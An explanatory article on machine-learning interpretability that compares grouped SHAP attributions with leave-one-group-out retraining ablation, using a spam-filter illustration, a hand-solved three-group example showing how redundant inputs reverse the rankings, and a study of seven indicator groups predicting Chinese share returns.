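# SHAP attributions and leave-one-group-out ablation: when they agree and why redundant inputs drive them apart

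## What the two measurements compute

Feature importance methods estimate how much each input of a machine-learning model contributes to its predictions or accuracy. Practitioners often want this estimate for groups of inputs, because a model may take hundreds of numbers that mean little individually. One common way to rank groups is to add up their SHAP values, which divide each prediction of a trained model among its inputs. Another is to retrain the model without a group and record how much accuracy falls. The two rankings often disagree, most clearly when two groups carry the same information in different forms.

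Suppose a spam filter has two groups of inputs. One is a text embedding, a list of 300 numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a message. The other is ten hand-made text features, such as message length, the number of links and the share of capital letters. An engineer and an auditor might both ask which group matters, but they need different measurements. The engineer would like to stop paying for the embedding and needs to know how well a filter could do without it. The auditor has to explain why the existing filter blocked a customer's message and needs to know what drove that filter's output.

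### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players, and let the value function $v$ be a rule that gives a payoff $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of them. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

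The bracket holds the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the rise in payoff when $i$ joins the players already in $S$. The sum runs over every subset that leaves $i$ out, including the empty set. If the players enter a room in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ enter before $i$, which happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. So $\phi_i$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each subset with one player, and 1/3 for the subset with both other players.

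The shares always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Players with identical marginal contributions get identical shares, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also gives each player the sum of their shares from two games when the games' payoffs are added together.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to a single prediction and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The players are the features, and the payoff is the model's output. An older method, Shapley regression values, obtains $v(S)$ by training a separate model on every subset of features, which is infeasible for the 310 features of the spam filter. SHAP uses the one fitted model and defines $v(S)$ as its expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The payoff is therefore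 the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction $f(x)$ when all of them are. If the filter gives a message a spam score of 0.9 and its average score is 0.3, the 310 SHAP values for that message, some positive and some negative, add up to 0.6. The calculation does not use the message's true label.

### Two ways to treat absent features

A fitted model needs a number in every input slot, so "only the features in $S$ are known" has to mean something definite for the rest. Let $x$ be the message in question, $X$ a random message, and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. The interventional value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones:

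$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function, which some papers call observational, draws them from cases that match the present ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional form, then approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which makes it easier to compute and turns it into the interventional form. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that the two forms are equal only when features are independent. A third convention replaces each absent feature with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the mean.

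Interventional draws can pair a message length of ten words with the embedding of a long essay, so part of the score reflects the model's behaviour on messages that could not exist. Conditional draws avoid this, but they can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index exactly zero, as it must for a feature the model doesn't use, while conditional SHAP gave it some credit because it helps predict waist circumference.

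The same paper illustrates the difference with the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so the three features get 1, 2 and 3 whatever their correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, we calculate that the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, so the correlated pair still gets 5 in total, but split more evenly.

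Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional form for explaining a particular model and the conditional form for learning about the process behind the data. A SHAP ranking of groups is incomplete unless it states which value function it uses. The choice could matter a lot for the spam filter. If the embedding already encodes message length and the filter ignores the separate length feature, only the conditional form will credit that feature.

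### From features to groups

SHAP usually gives one value per feature per prediction. Authors differ in how they combine these values into one number per group.

The most direct way to compute a group's SHAP value is to treat each group as a single player in the Shapley formula, as *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) does, so that all 300 embedding coordinates enter or leave together. This also reduces computation, because the sum for one feature among $M$ has $2^{M-1}$ terms, while the sum for one group among $G$ has $2^{G-1}$. For 50 features in five groups, this cuts the number of terms in each sum by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. To rank groups over many predictions, one then averages each group's absolute SHAP value.

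The other routes start from the feature values $\phi_j(x_k)$ for feature $j$ in prediction $k$, with $m$ predictions in all:

- **Signed sum:** add the values within the group, take the absolute value, and average over predictions, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \bigl|\sum_{j \in G} \phi_j(x_k)\bigr|$.
- **Absolute sum:** take absolute values first and then add, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \sum_{j \in G} |\phi_j(x_k)|$.
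- **Average over features:** divide the absolute sum by the number of features in the group.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) sums a group's signed SHAP values for each prediction, because the group totals then still add up to the prediction's difference from the average, provided every feature belongs to exactly one group. *GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026), a method for choosing medical predictors, averages over the features in a group. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) measures a group by the variance of its summed SHAP values across patients, so features that push predictions the same way raise the group's score and features that oppose each other lower it.

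These rules can reverse a ranking. In a simplified, hypothetical example, the embedding has only four coordinates, the hand-made group has two features, and one prediction has the SHAP values in the table's header.

| Rule | Embedding (+0.3, −0.2, +0.2, −0.1) | Hand-made (+0.3, +0.2) | Higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.20 | 0.50 | Hand-made |
| Absolute sum | 0.80 | 0.50 | Embedding |
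| Average over features | 0.20 | 0.25 | Hand-made |

The attributions of the embedding's coordinates largely cancel, as one might expect since the coordinates have no separate meaning, and the absolute sum counts the cancelling parts as importance. This sum is never smaller than the signed sum and tends to favour groups with many members. Averaging has the opposite fault because every feature with no effect lowers its group's score. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, simulated a group of six features with two useful ones and a group of two features with one useful one. Every useful feature had the same effect. The groups' Shapley scores, computed on predictive performance, were about 1.1 and 0.55. Dividing by group size changed them to about 0.18 and 0.27, which ranks the less informative group higher.

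Treating groups as players comes closest to the signed sum of single-feature Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree under the conditional value function if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group. Under the interventional value function, it is enough for the model to be such a sum, because absent groups are drawn independently of present ones anyway. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose an effect worth 6 appears only when two embedding coordinates and one hand-made feature are all present. Single-feature Shapley values give 2 to each, so the embedding gets 4 and the hand-made group gets 2. With groups as players, each group gets 3. In simulations with ten normally distributed features, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap also widened as features in different groups became more correlated, even for a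 linear model.

### Leave-one-group-out ablation

The second measurement needs no game theory. It goes like this:

1. Train a model on all groups and record its loss on held-out data.
2. Delete one group from both the training data and the held-out data.
3. Train a new model on what remains, with the same learning algorithm, and record its held-out loss.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, put the group back, and go on to the next group.

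In symbols, with $L$ the loss, $Y$ the true outcome, $f$ the model trained on everything and $f_{-G}$ the model trained without group $G$,

$$\Delta_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_{-G}(X_{-G}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr].$$

A positive value means that the model performed worse without the group. For accuracy, where higher is better, one reverses the subtraction. Because both models depend on the training sample, Au and colleagues estimate the difference by cross-validation, averaging it over several splits of the data. The estimate can be negative, either by chance or because the group made predictions worse. When the group is a single feature, the method is called LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out.

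The retraining in step 3 matters because it lets the model recover performance from the remaining inputs, which is called compensation. The word ablation is also used for a method that takes less computation, frozen-model ablation, which leaves the fitted model unchanged and overwrites a group's values with their mean or with random values. A common version, permutation importance, shuffles the group's values among the test cases, moving the whole group together to preserve the relations inside it. If the spam filter has learned to take message length from the hand-made feature, shuffling that feature lowers the filter's performance, even though the embedding may hold the same information. A retrained filter can learn to use the embedding instead, so a large loss under shuffling does not show that the group is worth keeping.

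The result of leave-one-group-out ablation depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of data. *Feature Importance* (2023) distinguishes importance in the underlying population from importance in a given estimator. Retraining without a group roughly estimates the population importance, but a model trained with a weak algorithm or a small sample can fail to use information that is in the inputs.

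### Where the two measurements part

Ablation by retraining fits into the Shapley framework once the payoff $v(S)$ changes to the held-out performance of a model trained on the groups in $S$. Leave-one-group-out ablation gives the last-in contribution, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{G\})$, which is what the group adds when all the others are already present. The first-in contribution, $v(\{G\}) - v(\emptyset)$, compares a model trained on that group alone with a guess that uses no inputs. The Shapley value of the same game gives each of these contributions a weight of $1/n$ and spreads the remaining weight over the group's contributions to the subsets in between. With two groups, it is the average of the first-in and last-in contributions.

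Au and colleagues report these quantities for a random forest that predicts heat value from humidity and two spectra in a set of 129 fossil-fuel samples. Each quantity is a difference in mean squared error, and a larger difference means the input is more important.

| Group | First-in (retrained) | Last-in (retrained) | Frozen-model shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared spectrum | 27.35 | 8.34 | 30.51 |
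| Ultraviolet-visible spectrum | 15.74 | −2.14 | 2.85 |
| Humidity | −12.17 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The ultraviolet-visible spectrum was quite useful by itself, but once the other groups were included, the forest did slightly better without it. Shuffling its values in the trained model still made the predictions worse, so the model was using it. With so few samples, the small values for groups added last could easily be noise, but the spectrum's drop from 15.74 by itself to about zero when added last is hard to attribute to chance alone.

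Three separate differences, then, lie between a SHAP ranking and a leave-one-group-out ranking.

SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs, while ablation measures how much the model's performance changes when a group of inputs is removed. If the spam filter has fitted noise in the embedding, that noise changes its scores, so SHAP attributes part of them to the embedding, even though removing the embedding might improve accuracy.

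**Fixed against retrained model.** SHAP holds the parameters still and varies the inputs. Ablation lets the learning algorithm find a new solution.

SHAP averages what a feature or group adds to every possible subset of the others. Ablation measures only what it adds when all the others are present. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) write leave-one-out scores and Shapley values as different weightings of the same set of predictions with features removed, so for a given model and removal rule, the two differ only in their weights.

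The differences can occur one at a time, as other measures in the literature show.

| Measure | Payoff | Model | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP group attribution | Model output | Fixed | Average over all |
| Frozen-model ablation | Performance | Fixed | Last-in only |
| Shapley value of retrained performance | Performance | Retrained | Average over all |
| Leave-one-group-out ablation | Performance | Retrained | Last-in only |

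The last two rows differ only in the subsets. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, for single features under squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models one could train. When SHAP and ablation disagree, one can use the middle rows to locate the cause. With seven groups, this takes eight training runs for leave-one-group-out ablation and up to 128 for the retrained Shapley value.

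### Redundancy and rank correlation

Redundancy between groups is how much of one group's information about the target is also available from the other groups. Correlation between inputs is an imperfect guide to it. Two groups may correlate strongly in ways that have nothing to do with spam, and an embedding may encode the number of links in a form that can't be read from any single coordinate. A group's first-in contribution minus its last-in contribution is a rough measure of its redundancy. For the ultraviolet-visible spectrum above, this is 15.74 − (−2.14) = 17.88. The measure is rough because groups can also be useful in combination, which raises the last-in contribution and can hide redundancy. Redundancy moves a group's last-in contribution towards zero, but the group still receives a share of the Shapley average.

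To express how far two rankings agree, researchers usually report a rank correlation, most often Spearman's ρ. Rank the $n$ groups from 1 to $n$ by each method, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of group $i$. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. If groups tie, each gets the average of the tied ranks, and ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the ranks. Because ρ uses only the ranks and not the size of the scores, a near-tie counts as much as a wide gap. Low values are common even among attribution methods that share a fitted model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median ρ between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

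In the fuel data, for example, shuffling ranks the near-infrared spectrum first, the ultraviolet-visible spectrum second and humidity third. Leave-one-group-out ablation keeps the near-infrared spectrum first and swaps the other two. The rank differences are 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2, so by our calculation ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

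## A three-group example solved by hand

Suppose an outcome depends on three groups of inputs, each reduced to a single number:

$$Y = A + B + 0.5C + \varepsilon.$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1. $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of $r = 0.95$, $C$ is independent of both, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of all three. In the spam filter, $A$ and $B$ might be two scores for how much a message reads like an advert, one from the embedding and one from the hand-made features, while $C$ might be the age of the sender's account. We assume there is enough training data to recover the true coefficients, so the fitted model is $f = A + B + 0.5C$. We calculated the figures for this example ourselves.

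### The ranking reverses

Because the model is linear and every input has mean 0, the interventional SHAP values for a single case are $a$, $b$ and $0.5c$. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the group attributions are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ does not affect these values.

It matters a great deal for ablation. Delete $A$ and retrain. For jointly normal variables with unit variance, the best prediction of $A$ from $B$ is $rB$, so the best model without $A$ is

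$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid B, C] = B + rB + 0.5C = 1.95B + 0.5C.$$

The weight on $B$ has risen from 1 to $1 + r$ to compensate for the loss of $A$. Suppose $a = 1.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The full model predicts 2.2. If we replace $A$ with its mean of 0 without retraining, the prediction drops to 1.0, whereas the retrained model predicts 1.95.

The retrained model still misses $A - rB$, the part of $A$ that cannot be predicted from $B$. Squared error therefore rises by the variance of this part, $1 - r^2 = 0.0975$. (The noise adds equally to the error of both models, so it cancels.) Removing $B$ instead raises squared error by the same amount. No other input can replace $C$, so when $C$ is removed, the weights on $A$ and $B$ stay at 1 and squared error rises by $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

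| Group | Mean absolute SHAP | Rise in squared error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.0975 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.0975 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 |

SHAP ranks $A$ and $B$ joint first and $C$ last, while ablation ranks $C$ first and $A$ and $B$ joint last. If tied groups get their average rank, Spearman's ρ is −1. With real data, chance would break the ties, and ρ would be −1 or −0.5 depending on how they broke.

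*Feature Importance* gives the loss from removing a feature from a linear model as the feature's squared coefficient times the variance that remains in it once the other features are known. For $A$ this is 1 × 0.0975, and for $C$ it is 0.25 × 1. The order therefore reverses only when $1 - r^2$ falls below 0.25, so the correlation must exceed about 0.87. At $r = 0.8$, which is still fairly strong redundancy, the loss from removing $A$ or $B$ would be 0.36, and both methods would rank $C$ last.

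The same paper also defines a normalised loss, which divides the loss by the remaining variance. Here it would give 1, 1 and 0.25, restoring the SHAP order. But for an exact copy it divides zero by zero. According to the paper, nobody can estimate the importance of a feature that the others predict perfectly.

### Which difference causes the reversal

SHAP and leave-one-group-out ablation differ in the quantity they measure, whether the model is retrained, and which subsets of groups they consider. This example is small enough that we can change these one or two at a time.

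Frozen-model ablation skips the retraining. Overwriting $A$ with its mean leaves an error equal to $A$, so squared error rises by the variance of $A$, which is 1. The losses for the three groups are 1, 1 and 0.25, which rank them in the same order as SHAP. Shuffling the values instead doubles each loss, because the error is then the difference between two independent draws of the same variable. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that this doubling holds for any linear model fitted by least squares, whatever the correlations between its features.

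The next method also retrains the model, but averages each group's contribution over all subsets. The payoff of a set of groups is the variance in $Y$ that a model trained on them can explain. A model with $A$ alone predicts $(1 + r)A$ and explains $(1 + r)^2 = 3.8025$. A model with both $A$ and $B$ explains the variance of their sum, $2 + 2r = 3.9$. $C$ adds 0.25 to any set. So $A$ contributes 3.8025 if it is added before $B$ and only 0.0975 if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so $A$'s average contribution is 1.95. The Shapley values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then 1.95, 1.95 and 0.25, which add up to the 4.15 that the inputs explain together.

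Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive a formula for this kind of model, with two correlated normal inputs and a third that is independent. With the coefficients above, the formula gives the same three numbers before they divide by total variance to get shares. They also prove that in a linear model with two correlated normal inputs, the Shapley value lies between the first-in and last-in contributions. In our example those are 3.80 and 0.10, so the range is wide.

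The last combination is to keep the model fixed, measure performance with absent groups set to their means, and average over subsets. This also gives 1.95, 1.95 and 0.25. The two averages match because Shapley values must add up to the total of 4.15, $C$ contributes 0.25 to every set, and $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so each must get half of the remaining 3.9.

| Model | Last-in only (A, B, C) | Average over all subsets (A, B, C) |
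|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1, 1, 0.25 | 1.95, 1.95, 0.25 |
| Retrained | 0.0975, 0.0975, 0.25 | 1.95, 1.95, 0.25 |

Only one of the four combinations ranks $C$ first. $B$ can replace $A$ only if $B$ is still present and retraining can give it more weight. The fixed model's weights cannot change. Averaging over subsets includes cases where $B$ is absent, and in those cases $A$ contributes a great deal.

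Averaging protects redundant groups only up to a point. Suppose the signal $2A$ arrives in $d$ identical copies instead of two near-copies. *Feature Importance* shows that the Shapley value of retrained performance then divides the total equally, so each copy gets $4/d$, which falls below $C$'s 0.25 once there are more than 16 copies. If the model spreads its weight evenly, each copy's SHAP attribution is $1.60/d$, which falls below $C$'s 0.40 with only five copies. SHAP and ablation then both rank $C$ first, even though the copies together still carry far more information than $C$.

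The figures for the fixed model also assume that it is linear everywhere. In the data, $A - B$ has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it rarely goes beyond ±0.95. Shuffling $A$ raises the standard deviation to 1.41 and puts about half of the shuffled cases outside that range, where the model saw almost no training data. A linear model with the right coefficients still predicts correctly there, but a more flexible model may not. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, and trained models on 2,000 cases. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three independent features with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger. For linear models, it gave the correct order.

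*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to the same extrapolation and proposes replacements that reduce or remove it. Interventional SHAP also combines values that never occur together, so with forests or neural networks it could overstate the importance of redundant groups as well. The gap between SHAP and ablation would then be wider than the linear example predicts.

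### Removing the pair together

The joint removal test compares the loss from removing two groups at once to the sum of their separate losses. Without $A$ and $B$, the best model is $0.5C$, and squared error rises by the variance of $A + B$, which is 3.9. The separate losses add up to 0.195, so the joint loss is 20 times as large. For $A$ and $C$, the joint loss is 0.3475, which equals the sum of the separate losses.

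An engineer who saw two low ablation scores and deleted both groups would lose 94 per cent of the variance that the inputs can explain. Deleting only $A$ and then repeating the ablation would prevent this, because the loss from removing $B$ would rise from 0.0975 to 3.8025.

If we merge $A$ and $B$ into one group, the disagreement disappears and both methods rank the merged group well above $C$. The merged group's SHAP value for a case is $a + b$, which has a variance of 3.9 and therefore a mean absolute value of 1.58, against 0.40 for $C$. The ablation losses are 3.9 for the merged group and 0.25 for $C$.

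This requires knowing which groups to merge. *Feature Importance* suggests starting with the feature of interest, adding the others one at a time from most to least correlated with it, and recalculating the loss at each step. Starting from $A$, the losses would be 0.0975, 3.9 after adding $B$, and 4.15 after adding $C$. The jump when $B$ is added shows that $B$ was the substitute for $A$.

However, neither correlation alone nor a reversed ranking is a safe guide to merging groups. If the correlation between $A$ and $B$ changes to −0.95 and everything else stays the same, SHAP still gives 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40, and ablation still gives 0.0975, 0.0975 and 0.25. But the two groups now nearly cancel, so their sum has a variance of only 0.1. Removing both gives a loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.195 from adding the separate losses. Neither group can replace the other. Each explains only 0.0025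 alone, so nearly all of the 0.1 they explain together depends on having both. The joint removal test distinguishes this case from redundancy, but the two original rankings can't, because they are the same in both cases.

Merging makes the methods agree here too, but now both rank $C$ first. The merged pair has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for $C$. This agreement depends on adding the pair's signed SHAP values before taking the absolute value. If we added their absolute values instead, the pair would score 1.60 and SHAP would still disagree with ablation. With a positive correlation of 0.95, the choice hardly matters (1.58 with signed values, 1.60 with absolute values), because $a$ and $b$ usually have the same sign.

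The finding that a reversal requires both retraining and last-in measurement holds for groups that duplicate each other, but not for every strongly correlated pair. When the correlation is −0.95, averaging over subsets gives $A$ and $B$ only 0.05 each in both the fixed and the retrained model, so $C$ ranks first even without last-in measurement.

### Independent groups

When $r = 0$, no group can compensate for another. The mean absolute SHAP values are still 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40, and all four combinations in the table of causes give ablation losses of 1, 1 and 0.25. For a linear model with independent normal inputs, the ablation loss is $\pi/2$ times the square of the mean absolute SHAP value. A larger attribution therefore means a larger loss, and the rank correlation is 1 for any number of groups, unless all the groups are tied.

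Some of this carries over to additive models that aren't linear. If $f$ is a sum of functions $g_j$, one per group, and the groups are independent, the SHAP value of group $j$ is $g_j$ minus its average. The mean squared SHAP value is then the variance of $g_j$, which is also the ablation loss, so mean squared SHAP and ablation rank the groups identically.

The mean absolute SHAP value, which is more commonly used, can still disagree with ablation. For example, a warning flag might appear in 1 per cent of messages and add 10 to the score. By our calculation, its ablation loss is 0.99, compared with 0.25 for $C$, but its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.20, half of $C$'s. Squared error gives extra weight to rare, large effects, so the two rankings can differ even without redundancy.

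Interactions can also make the retrained measures disagree. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, note that first-in, last-in and Shapley values coincide under squared error only in very special cases, such as additive models with independent inputs. In their counterexample, the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and a third input $Q$ correlates with $Z$. None of the three inputs predicts the outcome alone. If the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.95, their formulas give last-in values of 0.0975 for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$. $Z$ and $W$ have the same role in the product, but $Z$ gets a lower value because $Q$ can partly replace it.

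These values assume ideal models, and trained models only approximate them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how closely, using simulated data that included redundant pairs and inputs that had no effect but correlated with one that did. They trained six kinds of model on 200 or 1,000 cases, then removed one input at a time and retrained. For linear outcomes, the average Spearman correlation between the estimated and exact losses was between 0.88 and 0.93, excluding pure-noise inputs. For outcomes made only of products, it was between 0.65 and 0.76 for the five flexible models and about zero for the linear one. Hand calculation seems a decent guide to ablation results when effects add up, and a weaker one when they interact.

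### Two models with almost the same error

So far the fitted model has been $A + B + 0.5C$. Another model, $2A + 0.5C$, ignores $B$. Their predictions differ by $B - A$, which has variance $2(1 - r) = 0.1$, so the second model's squared error is 0.1 higher. That increase is about 2 per cent of the variance the inputs can explain, and it might be too small to notice on a small test set.

Their interventional SHAP values have little in common. The second model gives $A$ an attribution of 1.60 and $B$ exactly zero.

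Training could produce either model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, gives these two groups the same penalty in both models (1 + 1 in the first, 2 + 0 in the second). Small differences in the training sample can then determine which model results. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first model and 4 in the second, so it favours spreading the weight.

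Conditional SHAP narrows the difference. In the model $2A + 0.5C$, knowing $B$ alone moves the expected output by $2rb = 1.9b$, because $B$ predicts $A$. If $A$ is already known, $B$ adds nothing. The SHAP value of $B$ is the average of these two contributions, $0.95b$, which leaves $2a - 0.95b$ for $A$. In the first model, the same method gives $A$ a value of $a + \tfrac{r}{2}(a - b)$ and $B$ a value of $b + \tfrac{r}{2}(b - a)$.

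| Fitted model | Interventional SHAP (A, B, C) | Conditional SHAP (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| $A + B + 0.5C$ | 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.40 |
| $2A + 0.5C$ | 1.60, 0, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.76, 0.40 |

An unused near-copy thus gets almost as much credit as the group that the model uses, and an exact copy would get the same amount. Iooss and Prieur find this for explained variance too. When a model's output equals its first input, a second input that the model does not use receives a share of $\rho^2/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two inputs. With a correlation of 0.95, that share is 45 per cent.

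Ablation gives a third result for the model $2A + 0.5C$. If retraining finds the best weights, the model without $A$ is $1.95B + 0.5C$, whose error is 0.0025 lower than the original model's. Removing $B$ lowers the error by the same amount. So $A$ has an ablation loss of roughly zero even though it supplies most of the original model's output, and $C$ ranks first again. Conditional SHAP also disagrees with ablation, because it ranks $C$ last for both models.

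Chen and colleagues describe interventional SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data". Interventional SHAP gives $B$ no credit when the model ignores it, while conditional SHAP credits $B$ for the information it carries about the output, whether or not this model uses $B$ to get that information.

They tested each on a task meant to suit it. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lender LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is close to guaranteed, since in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is the change in output from setting a feature to its mean. But the test does show how conditional SHAP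 would mislead a rejected applicant. Someone told to improve $B$ would get the same score as before, because the model $2A + 0.5C$ doesn't use $B$.

The second task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated set and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP. The lasso may drop a gene that affects the response, just as a fitted model of $2A + 0.5C$ would leave out $B$ in our example even though $B$ matters to $Y$.

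Interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty and so spreads weight over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. In terms of the example, they changed the model from something like $2A$ to something like $A + B$, so the interventional values credited both groups.

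*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out a further practical drawback of conditional SHAP, which is that it requires estimates of how the absent features behave given the present ones. Our example avoids this problem because normality makes the answer $rB$, but nobody knows the corresponding rule for a 300-number text embedding. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions of SHAP for linear models on US census data and still calls the choice between them controversial.

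*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which is to model how the other features would change if someone set one of them to a given value. The result depends on why $A$ and $B$ correlate. If a common cause drives both, changing $B$ does nothing to $A$, and the paper shows that the causal values equal the interventional ones. If $A$ and $B$ influence each other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. For the model $2A + 0.5C$, we calculate that $B$ gets $0.95b$ if $B$ causes $A$, and nothing if $A$ causes $B$. The data could look the same in all these cases, so this method requires causal knowledge from outside the data set.

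## Seven groups of indicators for predicting Chinese share returns

The three-group example assumed known coefficients and unlimited data. Neither assumption holds for share returns, because most of their movement is noise and useful predictors tend to overlap. In June 2026, Han and co-authors applied both measurements to a model that predicts returns on 3,632 A-shares (yuan-traded shares of mainland Chinese companies), using data from 2009 to 2019. The model takes 13 features in seven groups, including momentum (a share's past returns), turnover (how much of a company's stock changes hands), volatility, size, valuation ratios (price relative to measures such as earnings) and fundamentals from company accounts.

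The model is XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting that builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Han and co-authors trained it on rolling 60-month windows and tested it on 55 later months, where its mean AUC was 0.547. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

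An edge of 0.047 over guessing is small, but it can be valuable in a share market. The fifth of shares with the highest scores returned 2.38 percentage points a month more than the fifth with the lowest. The small edge makes the rankings harder to compare, though, because the ablation losses of all seven groups have to be detected within that 0.047.

### How the study measured each group

The SHAP values come from TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) showed that a tree's structure makes it possible to calculate these values exactly without going through every subset of features.

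Han and co-authors report a Spearman's ρ of 0.54 and a Kendall's τ of 0.24 between the SHAP and ablation rankings. By our calculation, summing the features' mean absolute SHAP values within each group reproduces both figures.

Each ablation deleted one group and reran the whole procedure, so the model was retrained in every window and could compensate for the missing group. The study then compared the mean AUC over the test months with that of the full model. If each test month has its own model, the full model takes 55 training runs and the seven ablations take another 385.

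| Group | SHAP rank | Ablation rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Turnover | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Size | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fundamentals | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Valuation ratios | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Volatility and one other group | 6 and 7 | 6 and 5 | 0 and 4 |

We worked out turnover's ablation rank and the order of the last three groups from the published correlations and attribution shares, which fit only one arrangement. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(7 × 48) = 0.54.

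Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of groups that the two methods rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven groups make 21 pairs. The methods agree on 13 and disagree on 8, so τ = (13 − 8)/21 = 0.24.

Turnover and momentum together receive 58.2 per cent of the attribution, on average across 50 industry groups. When attributions are summed within each group of features, momentum receives the most and turnover the second most. But when the model is retrained after a group is removed, accuracy falls less without momentum than without size, fundamentals or turnover.

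### Is turnover replaceable and size necessary?

Han and co-authors interpret the gap to mean that the model relies on turnover but could get much of the same information from other groups, whereas no other group can replace size. The same pattern appeared in the three-group example, where $A$ and $B$ could replace each other and $C$ had no substitute. This interpretation is plausible for shares because heavy trading often accompanies large price movements, so momentum and volatility could carry some of the same information as turnover.

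The ranks support this less than one might expect. Turnover falls by only one place, and removing it still reduces performance more than removing any of four other groups. Momentum falls by three places, so if a fall in rank indicates substitutability, momentum is the better candidate.

The rise of size is even harder to interpret. SHAP ranks the top four groups as momentum, turnover, size and fundamentals. In the ablation ranking, momentum and turnover fall below the other two, which moves size from third to first and fundamentals from fourth to second. Size and fundamentals keep their relative order, so their rise may reflect only the fall of the two groups above them. $C$ rose in the same way in the three-group example, although nothing about $C$ had changed.

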